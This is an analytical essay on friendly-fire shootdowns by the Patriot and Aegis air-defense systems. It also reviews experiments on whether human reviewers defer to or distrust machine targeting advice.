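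Hawley puts most of the blame on how the Army prepared its crews. Patriot units taught people to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but the Army did not fully fix the problem or teach crews about it. Training was mostly rote drills, and inexperienced soldiers often filled key positions. The Army board wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" a weapon for crews with so little training.

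In Hawley's view, the crew became a formality as a result. An automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and the official requirement for "positive human control" could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Hawley had warned the Army against automatic mode more than a decade earlier, in an unpublished 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

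Hawley's diagnosis fits the Tornado shootdown fairly well. The British board also found that crews learned to trust the system and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. A crew trained differently might have waited for the track to change, but even a suspicious crew would have had almost nothing to check the label against. Hawley's team called the crews' mistake automation bias, but strictly speaking that term applies only when evidence against the machine is available, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little.

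Blind trust explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. Commanders had put the launchers on standby because they no longer trusted the system to fire by itself. According to Hawley, the director misunderstood what the launchers would do in automatic mode, so this case supports the complaint about training better than the one about trust. Inattention also explains little. The crews noticed the track and acted on it in both shootdowns, although Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

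Ding looks at an earlier cause, the way the military buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, a contractor works through requirements, design, development and testing in order, and users try the product only near the end. Ding argues that this causes accidents by producing confusing displays and controls, missing weaknesses that users would have noticed, and making known faults too expensive to fix. Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, worked this way. Testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and the fault was still there in 2003. Ding thinks earlier contact with users could have shown the designers that crews needed criteria they could adapt to the local enemy.

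That explains the Tornado's misclassification well, but not the delayed communications equipment, the missing Mode 1 codes or the Tornado's own power failure. For the F/A-18, Ding accepts that the ghost tracks would have been difficult to discover during development. Users seem more likely to have been able to find the hidden danger in the standby measure, but units improvised that measure in the middle of a war.

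Hawley and Ding both trace the crews' failings to decisions that developers made years earlier, and Ding draws heavily on Hawley's work. They differ more over whether better crews would have helped. Ding thinks more experienced operators would probably not have reduced the risk much, because they would have had so little time and information to override the system. In the Tornado case, the British finding about delay is evidence against this, because the crew needed no extra information to wait.

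A later Army test also makes it hard to blame the software alone. By 2006 the Army had revised Patriot's software to correct problems from the war. The crews in the test had not reached their training goals, and Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". Ding could fairly answer that the same procurement process had produced the new software. But the test is at least consistent with Hawley's view that fixing the software is not enough without expert crews.

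### If an enemy had caused the same errors

Both errors were accidental, so they cannot show how often a crew would catch a deliberate one. An enemy would have to create a convincing track at the right moment, which may be difficult. Crews warned about spoofing might also have been more suspicious than crews told to trust the system.

Once a false track appeared, however, even a simple one could deceive a crew. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol, a course straight toward them and an unanswered IFF query. A spoofed track with those features would have looked the same, and nothing in their training would have helped them tell the difference. An enemy could also have deliberately created some of the conditions that arose by chance. Jamming the radio relay would have isolated the battery even more than the missing equipment did, and a false signal that reached two radars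 at once might have produced the same misleading agreement as the interference near Karbala.

The reaction to the shootdowns would also have been useful to an enemy. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, and Hawley judges that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came after that, but an opponent who had caused two such errors on purpose could then have fired real missiles at a much weaker defense.

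## Why did warship crews misread their own data in 1988 and 2024?

The Patriot crews in Iraq acted on a wrong label from their software and had little to check it against. On July 3, 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had correct measurements on their consoles but still shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system links a powerful radar to computers that can track several hundred aircraft at once. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down one US Navy jet and narrowly missed a second.

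The main source for the 1988 case is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded Aegis's measurements and most operators' button presses, so they could compare the crew's recollections with the recorded data.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

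That morning an Iranian gunboat fired on Vincennes's helicopter. At 10:13 a.m. Iranian time the cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, opened fire on two groups of boats. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Aegis detected the Airbus almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. An operator labeled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track coming from Iran.

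The crew checked a list of airline flights but missed this one, which was listed for 9:50 and had left 27 minutes late. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history command, blames the oversight on the delay, a time-zone change between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the darkness of the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship.

The airliner's IFF replied in Mode III throughout, which civilian and military aircraft both use. But about three minutes after takeoff, the identification supervisor reported a single reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The supervisor's IFF panel accepted replies only from a set distance, which did not update as the aircraft moved. The supervisor had selected Flight 655 while it was over the runway and did not adjust the panel for almost 90 seconds, so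 the panel was still accepting replies from the airfield after the airliner had flown on. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft parked there could have sent the Mode II reply, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice network, and another operator put the tag "F-14" on a large shared screen. The tactical information coordinator, who kept the rest of the room informed about aircraft, queried the track again and got only Mode III, but still reported the aircraft to other ships as an F-14.

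The crew's radio warnings identified the aircraft in increasingly definite terms. On the military distress frequency, they addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" at 10:19, an "Iranian fighter" at 10:21 and an "Iranian F-14" at 10:22. The warnings also correctly gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 9,000. Although these altitudes showed that the aircraft was climbing, the crew soon reported that it was diving.

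Meanwhile, a round jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. The captain, Will Rogers, told the task force commander that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. The commander agreed on condition that Rogers warned the aircraft first, but had no way to verify the identification in time. One officer noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

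Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. The altitudes he heard were right until about 10:23:45. Then the coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although the coordinator's own console showed it climbing. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. The first missile hit 38 seconds later, striking the airliner, which was at 13,500 feet and still inside its air corridor.

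### How one label shaped the rest of the evidence

Fogarty could not match the reports of descent to the tapes and asked the Navy's medical corps for help. A psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived after the hearings had closed and suggested "scenario fulfillment", which means reading incoming data to fit an event one already expects. Fogarty wrote that the coordinator appeared to have distorted the data "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The coordinator reported a number that was not on the display, which goes further than choosing the more alarming of two interpretations. However, the diagnosis was made after the event, and the medical team said only that the concept could be seen as applying.

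The F-14 label gave several ambiguous clues a hostile meaning:

| What the crew noticed | How it fitted an attacking F-14 | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No answer to radio warnings | The pilot was ignoring them | The pilots were busy with the climb and probably not listening to that frequency |
| No radar signals | An F-14 can attack with its radar off | The airliner's weather radar was hard to detect from the ship, if it was on at all |
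| Three to four miles off the center of the air corridor | Airliners usually kept to the center | The corridor was 20 miles wide |
| IFF replies in Mode III | Iranian military aircraft used it too | It is the normal civilian mode |
| An Iranian patrol plane turned toward the ship | It was finding targets for the F-14 | It had told the ship that it was on a search mission and would stay clear |

None of these clues distinguishes a fighter from an airliner well. Altitude, the reading that the crew got wrong, distinguishes them better. Fogarty called it one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

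The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. F-14s had flown from Bandar Abbas on each of the previous eight days, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. Over the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. Yet at least 1,775 airline flights passed through Oman's air traffic control center in one week that July. Someone who considered all the traffic over the Gulf, rather than only the aircraft that ships had to challenge, would expect an airliner.

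Fear of deception made signs that the aircraft was civilian less convincing. The Navy's orders for the region warned that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that seemed to be behaving normally until the last moment. In endorsing the findings, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, similarly argued that an attacker would probably prefer to fly in an air corridor if that confused the target. On this reasoning, a civilian IFF code and route do little to clear an aircraft, which made it harder for the crew to recognize a real airliner.

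The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Crowe thought that Rogers would have treated the aircraft the same way without the F-14 label, because it would still have been "assumed hostile". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he also told reporters that the descent reports began only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers fired, when Rogers already had permission. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that the last report of descent "may have been pivotal". Crist has the better argument, because Rogers had permission at 20 miles and chose to wait for more evidence, so what he heard in the last half minute probably affected his decision.

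### What USS Sides made of the same aircraft

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was following Flight 655 on its own radar. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, had heard that the aircraft was an F-14. He ordered radio warnings and then directed the ship's missile radar at the aircraft. A fighter would probably have reacted, but the airliner had no equipment to detect the radar and flew on.

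Carlson told Fogarty's investigators that he had judged the aircraft to be no threat because it would not pass close to Sides, it was sending out no radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and similar flights had occurred before. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the Iranian patrol plane. Two members of the crew thought the first aircraft was a regular airline flight. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

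Cox writes that Carlson concluded the aircraft was an airliner, and kept quiet because he assumed Vincennes, with Aegis, had a better picture than he did. The investigation supports only a weaker version of this account. Carlson's point about what an F-14 could do to a ship suggests that he had not ruled one out.

The crew of Sides had a less advanced radar than Vincennes but reached a sounder judgment from much the same measurements. This is not a fair comparison, because Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying toward it. But the crew's judgment was independent evidence, since it came from a different radar and crew, and Rogers never received it. The ships automatically exchanged track data, but not their crews' opinions about what the tracks were.

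### Stress, displays, or a machine that the crew overruled?

Fogarty thought that stress and fixation on the task may have played a major role. The gunfire, the sharp turn and the coordinator's shouting are consistent with this. He also suggested that the coordinator may simply have swapped the range and altitude figures on the readout, or called out only the range, which was falling, while listeners took it for altitude. Some of the apparent misreading may also be false memory. Several operators recalled seeing the aircraft at about 7,800 feet, but the tapes show that it passed that altitude only after the missiles had hit, as it fell toward the sea.

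The displays also made it hard to see whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, so someone had to compare successive numbers on a small console readout. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had a readout directly in front of him but did not check it before passing on the reports of descent. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

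Dotterway's 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, found a more specific fault in how track numbers were handled. Aegis first gave Flight 655 the track number 4474. USS Sides reported it as 4131, and Aegis merged the two tracks and kept 4131 without alerting anyone. Another ship then happened to give the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. In Rogers's account, he asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed in the number, and the answer described the A-6.

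The tapes support part of this account. At 10:22 one console displayed 4474 for five seconds, showing an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Flight 655 never went faster than about 385 knots, but members of the crew remembered 445 or 450. Stress alone does not easily explain why they would have arrived at the A-6's speed. But 4474 had dropped out of the ship's system by about 10:23:40, and according to the investigation, the coordinator repeatedly reported descent after that. The mix-up could have produced the wrong speed and perhaps an early report of descent, but not the later reports. Dotterway also relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who had an interest in the explanation.

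Dotterway concludes that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought. That may be right, but the track-number fault and scenario fulfillment could both have contributed. The fault could have given the crew a false figure, and people who already believed that an F-14 was attacking had no reason to question it. Someone who thought the aircraft was an airliner would have been surprised to hear that it was diving at the ship, and might have checked again.

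Fogarty's investigation found that the Aegis data were accurate, and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on them alone. It did not show that Aegis had identified a civilian aircraft and the crew overruled it. Crowe noted that the Navy had "never advertised" Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Aegis measured the course, speed and altitude and recorded the IFF code. People supplied the labels, first "unknown assumed enemy" and then "F-14", so the only label in the system was a hostile one.

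This makes the case different from the Patriot shootdowns. Rogers's own staff, not a machine, identified Flight 655 as an F-14, and he was in effect reviewing their identification. The crew neither followed bad automated advice nor rejected good advice. The instruments were reliable, but Rogers received their readings through other people's reports.

After the investigation the Navy planned changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

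### The Gettysburg shootdown

Thirty-six years later, the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts were in the Red Sea, fighting Yemen's Houthi movement. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg, which ran the group's air defense, fired at two F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier. The Navy released its investigation a year later, with many of the conclusions blacked out.

The two systems that should have marked the jets as friendly were unreliable. Air Force Times reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours earlier that night, and that Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been faulty for weeks. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the IFF display sometimes showed old information or failed to match replies to tracks.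 The crew also kept the radar's coverage reduced until shortly before the shooting because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, and the radar plane overhead had problems too.

The crew on watch did not know about the IFF fault. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had just come on shift and that the returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. Others on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. That belief made the lack of a friendly signal look like evidence that the jets were hostile. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had drawn a similar conclusion when they received no signal from its transponder, which had probably failed.

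Gettysburg's crew also had reason to expect missiles. The carrier had launched its first strikes on Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew mistook the two jets for more cruise missiles. Public accounts do not show whether software or a person first classified the jets as missiles.

Within about a minute, the cruiser fired one missile at each jet. The two aviators in the first jet saw the missile turn toward them and ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet was ready to eject when the other missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

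A military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the strike group's duty officer, gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. By then, both missiles had long since been fired. The delay mattered mainly for the third jet and anyone else in the air, because people who had been told of the mistake still did not act on it. The War Zone also reports that Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

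It is less clear than in 1988 how much of this crew's error came from misreading good data and how much from missing data. The report mentions "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly, but the published accounts do not list them all. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes human causes, citing too little training together, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not press their doubts on those in charge. Gettysburg had been with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days. But blaming the crew alone would be too simple, because the IFF fault also affected other ships, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

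The two investigations judged the captains by different standards. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he was given, much of which was wrong. The 2025 report judged the decision by Gettysburg's captain against the "totality of information" available and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Rogers would probably have fared worse under the later standard, since the correct altitude was available a few feet away from him.

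### How little an opponent would have to fake

Neither crew is known to have been deceived, so any lesson about deliberate deception is an inference. The most likely lesson is that an opponent needs to change less of the evidence when the deception matches what the crew already expects.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a crew already in a fight is easier to deceive. Suppose a crew fires once it thinks the odds are 10 to 1 that an aircraft is attacking. On a quiet day, the crew might start with odds of 1 to 100, so an opponent would have to supply evidence strong enough to multiply those odds by 1,000. Three independent false clues, each multiplying the odds by ten, would be enough. If the crew is already in a fight and starts from even odds, it takes only one such clue.

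The Vincennes crew misread their data in large part because of one stray IFF reply. An enemy who wanted an American ship to shoot down an airliner could have tried to send that reply deliberately, during a gunfight it had also started. The rest of the evidence could have been genuine, because the crew would have interpreted the radio silence and missing radar signals to fit their expectations.

An opponent might not need a false signal against a crew like Gettysburg's. It could fire real missiles, jam the ship's IFF and data link, and wait for the carrier's own jets to return. But crews would probably notice heavy jamming, and the faults on Gettysburg caused harm partly because the people on watch did not know about them. The opponent would therefore want interference that made the systems appear to be working but detecting no friendly aircraft.

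Any measurement that the opponent leaves unaltered can expose such a deception, as the airliner's altitude could have exposed the mistaken label on Vincennes. That would have depended on whether someone who doubted the label checked the altitude, and whether the captain listened to them.

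## Do people defer to a machine's target recommendation or distrust it?

Critics of automated weapons often predict automation bias, meaning that human reviewers will approve whatever the machine proposes, even when there is evidence that it is wrong. People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or rejecting it more readily than the same advice from a person. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that legal and ethical writers have repeated the prediction of automation bias until it risks becoming conventional wisdom, and have largely overlooked algorithm aversion.

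Automation bias takes two forms. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as approving an attack on an airliner because the software labeled it a missile. An error of omission is missing something, such as an aircraft's civilian code, because the machine did not flag it.

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied professional pilots in flight simulators and found two kinds of error. Pilots missed faults that the automation failed to report. They also shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning, although their other instruments showed nothing wrong. Mosier and Skitka called the automated message a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking", meaning pilots used it as a shortcut instead of checking the instruments.

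Clear wartime cases of algorithm aversion are harder to find, so the evidence on it comes mostly from experiments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) offers USS Vincennes as a wartime case, stating that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. However, Aegis had not identified the aircraft's type.

### How often people took wrong advice about an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of the military experiments, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a guide to the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer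 and could not see every feature clearly.

In most rounds, a "team member" gave an opinion after the participant answered, and the participant could then change the answer. The team member was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right. In about one in nine rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and each question had two possible answers, so it contradicted the first answer about half the time. People therefore gave way in at most about 46% of disagreements. They switched more often in the harder rounds and less often if they had done well in practice. Most had not done well, with an average practice score of 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing.

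Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with middling familiarity with AI were the most likely to change their answers on an algorithm's advice. They switched 29% of the time, compared with 19% for the least familiar people and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this peak as automation bias among people who know a little about AI and overestimate their understanding. But people could switch to a right or a wrong answer, so these rates measure how much they relied on the algorithm, and only indirectly how often it misled them.

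In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They counted only the easier rounds with advice from the AI, in which a participant could check the answer against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of them.

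### What the West Point percentages are shares of

Each percentage is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 such rounds, and the civilians did so in 143 of 1,592.

Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. The estimated error rate was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These rates are about twice as high as the earlier ones, mainly because they are calculated over about half as many rounds. They are the better measure of how often wrong advice changed someone's mind.

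The 45% figure is much less informative. Kahn and colleagues say they selected cases in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant's answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would produce only about 524 advised rounds in total. The 516 rounds counted must therefore include some in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching AI advice and kept the answer would then count as having "rejected" right advice.

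The size of the figure supports the same conclusion. The cadets' 229 supposed rejections are nearly nine-tenths of the roughly 258 rounds in which the AI was right. Cadets had answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly, so only about 60 of those 258 rounds should have started with a wrong answer that the AI could correct. Real rejections of correct advice would then make up at most 12% of all rounds. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups, but these numbers cannot establish that. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

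The same problem affects the encouraging figures. Someone who had already misidentified the aircraft the same way as the AI had no reason to switch answers, so that person does not count toward the 8.3% or the 18.2%, but would still have approved a wrong identification. The table estimates how 100 rounds with wrong advice would end, assuming that people were as accurate at first as they had been in practice and that nobody abandoned an answer the AI confirmed.

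| Out of 100 rounds with wrong AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first and stayed right | 69 | 34 |
| Right at first, then followed the AI | 8 | 18 |
| Wrong at first, and the AI agreed | 23 | 48 |
| Wrong final answer | 31 | 66 |

On this estimate, the cadets rejected about 69% of the AI's mistakes and the civilians about a third. Most of the wrong final answers in both groups came from people who had misread the picture themselves. Both percentages combine friendly aircraft that the AI labeled hostile with hostile aircraft that it labeled friendly, so even they are not quite catch rates for false targets.

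Kahn and colleagues credit the cadets' better results to military education and training with AI, though they say they cannot prove it. The AI part of that explanation looks weak, because background in AI made no detectable difference in their regression. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% right in practice against the civilians' 52%. The regression adjusts for this, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, in return for a little course credit. The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots came into wide use in between.

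Cadets made less than half as many errors of commission as civilians of about the same age. Whatever the cause, this gap is evidence against Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the general public is a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft.

### When there is nothing to check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference with a task that depended on memory. Participants played a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight gray images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

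The robot warned participants that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, 135 people in a laboratory changed their identification 58% of the time, and 423 people online did so 67% of the time. When it agreed, both groups kept their answers at least about 98% of the time, which supports the assumption behind the table above.

This deference made participants less accurate. The laboratory group's first answers were right 72% of the time, so the robot, which objected at random, was wrong in about 72% of its objections. If participants had ignored it, their accuracy would have stayed at 72%, but it fell to 54% after an objection. In the online group, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

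Less certain people were more likely to defer to the machine. In the laboratory, participants who switched their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who didn't. Horowitz and Kahn found a similar pattern, with people switching more often in hard rounds and after doing badly in practice. Reviewers' uncertainty is the best-supported explanation for why the experiments disagree, because it accounts for differences both within and between them.

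In an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 military cadets act as remote gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. The cadets watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon in some and a phone or camera in others. They were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

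The labels did not detectably improve or worsen the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets were confident enough in what they saw to ignore the labels. With 81 people and 12 clips each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But the explanation fits the other results, since a gunner who can see that someone is holding a camera doesn't need software to identify it.

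Operators of real weapons can be in either position. An analyst with a clear video feed is like the Australian gunner, while an air-defense operator who sees a symbol and a few numbers is more like Holbrook's participants, who could check the robot's assessment only against a fading memory.

### Machine advisers compared with human ones

Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser in their experiments, so their participants might have deferred just as much to a person. The aircraft experiments did include human analysts. When Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training", participants followed the human slightly more than the AI. When they described the adviser as still in training, participants followed the AI more. For the West Point cadets, it made no significant difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. They switched nearly twice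 as often for a fully tested adviser as for one still in training, which is sensible given what the researchers told them.

Even after months of working with an adviser, people may respond to its advice in much the same way whether it is a robot or a human. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot assistant or a human one. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After advice to minimize total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Nearly all of them changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether people catch mistaken targets. The results do suggest that much of what looks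 like deference to machines is a general readiness to take advice.

The clearest sign of distrust comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 military personnel used a close replica of a real AI system for proposing targets. Shereshevsky, who ran the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detail about the information behind the recommendation. Designers can build this kind of explanation into the display. The abstract calls the result "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" (reposted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military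 Support*, 2026).

These experiments measured officers' willingness to approve strikes, not their accuracy in telling real targets from false ones. Suppose officers approve 80 of 100 strikes when a human proposes them and 70 of the same 100 when an AI does. The ten extra refusals might all involve false targets or all involve real ones. A general reluctance to approve changes the criterion, c, but not the sensitivity, d′. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives separate approval rates for right and wrong recommendations.

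The finding that more detail removed the gap is ambiguous for the same reason. Showing the details helps if they would expose a false target, but if they only make a recommendation seem more credible, reviewers could approve more false targets than before.

Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in the study, but calls it a single study with clear limitations. It usefully corrects the claim that soldiers will automatically trust a computer over a colleague. It is also more compatible with Holbrook's result than it seems, because an officer can be more reluctant to approve a strike recommended by an AI than one recommended by a human, and still defer to the AI when unsure what a blurry picture shows.

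### Time, stakes and who judges first

Time pressure explains less of the disagreement between the experiments than one might expect. Holbrook's participants saw the images only briefly but had unlimited time to decide, and they deferred more than participants in the other experiments. In the aircraft experiments, the harder rounds had both shorter time limits and better-hidden features, so the results cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of less visible features.

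Research on algorithm aversion suggests that high stakes should make people warier of machines, and the Israeli results on collateral damage fit that idea. But Holbrook and colleagues explicitly reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and most still gave way when the robot disagreed. Participants resisted more when their first answer had been "civilian" than when it had been "enemy", so the overall laboratory rate of 58% for giving way probably overstates how readily they switched from "civilian" to "enemy".

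No participant in these experiments could kill anyone, lose a ship by refusing to fire or face an inquiry afterwards. Real stakes might make a reviewer more careful about approving a strike on a distant building, but less willing to question a warning of an incoming missile. The experiments mostly tested situations closer to the strike on a building.

Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments committed to an answer before they heard the advice. This order lets researchers see who changed their mind, but it also gives participants a view of their own to defend. A weapon's operator usually sees the machine's label first and may never form a separate opinion that could conflict with it. The experiments therefore probably understate deference, although none of them compared the two orders. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which steps that made people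 think analytically reduced their overtrust in AI, which is consistent with this explanation.

### What these experiments leave out

Each participant in the West Point survey worked alone online, with input from one adviser, and took a median of 12 minutes. Real reviewers work in crews and under commanders. The Patriot and Aegis crews who shot down friendly or civilian aircraft acted partly on what other people told them, and the survey did not include that influence.

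The advisers in the aircraft and drone experiments were also wrong about half the time, and a military would probably not field a system that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies, partly because they lose vigilance over long error-free periods. Experiments with a poor adviser may therefore make reviewers look more alert than they would be with a good one. However, participants got no feedback during the test rounds, so they had little chance to learn how bad the advice was. Holbrook's online group rated the ability of the robot that gave random advice at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

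Reviewers can also defer to a machine because of how their organization works, rather than because of their own psychology. Early news reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets from Lavender, a system that searches for suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, commanders made the important decision before any reviewer looked at a target. A reviewer who correctly follows a lax rule shows no bias in an experiment, but still approves false targets.

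None of these experiments measured errors of omission either, a gap that matters most for reviewers on the loop. When participants in the aircraft experiments received no advice, they had no chance to revise their answers, so Kahn and colleagues could not tell whether the lack of advice had affected them.

### Wrong advice with evidence to match

The largest gap is that none of these teams gave trained operators false targets that an adversary had built to deceive the operators' own system, and then counted how many false and real targets the operators refused. Horowitz and Kahn, Kahn and colleagues, and Holbrook and colleagues assigned wrong advice at random, and Dobos and colleagues wrote the wrong labels themselves. Neither the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* nor Shereshevsky's account describes an adversary choosing the errors.

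Random wrong advice is comparatively easy to reject because the evidence still contradicts it. When the AI called a friendly aircraft hostile in one of the easier rounds, the wings and tail still matched the friendly aircraft in the guide, so anyone who checked could find the mistake. An opponent who builds a decoy tries to give it the features that the reviewer will check, so that a careful check seems to confirm the machine's error.

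The difference can be put in a formula. Let a be the share of reviewers who would judge the target correctly on their own, and s the share of those who give way to wrong advice. If reviewers keep an answer that the machine confirms, then

share of false targets approved = (1 − a) + a × s

For the cadets, a was about 0.77 and s about 0.11 (of the 77 who began with the right answer, 8 followed the AI). These values give the 0.31 in the table. Training that eliminated deference would lower it to 0.23.

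Suppose that an opponent's decoy is good enough to reduce a to 0.40, a figure chosen only for illustration. With the same s, reviewers approve 64% of the decoys, and eliminating deference lowers this only to 60%. An attack that fools the machine but looks absurd to a person, like the patterned turtle, leaves a close to 1, so nearly all of the remaining risk comes from deference, s. Teaching reviewers to distrust the machine should therefore help much more against adversarial patterns than against good decoys.

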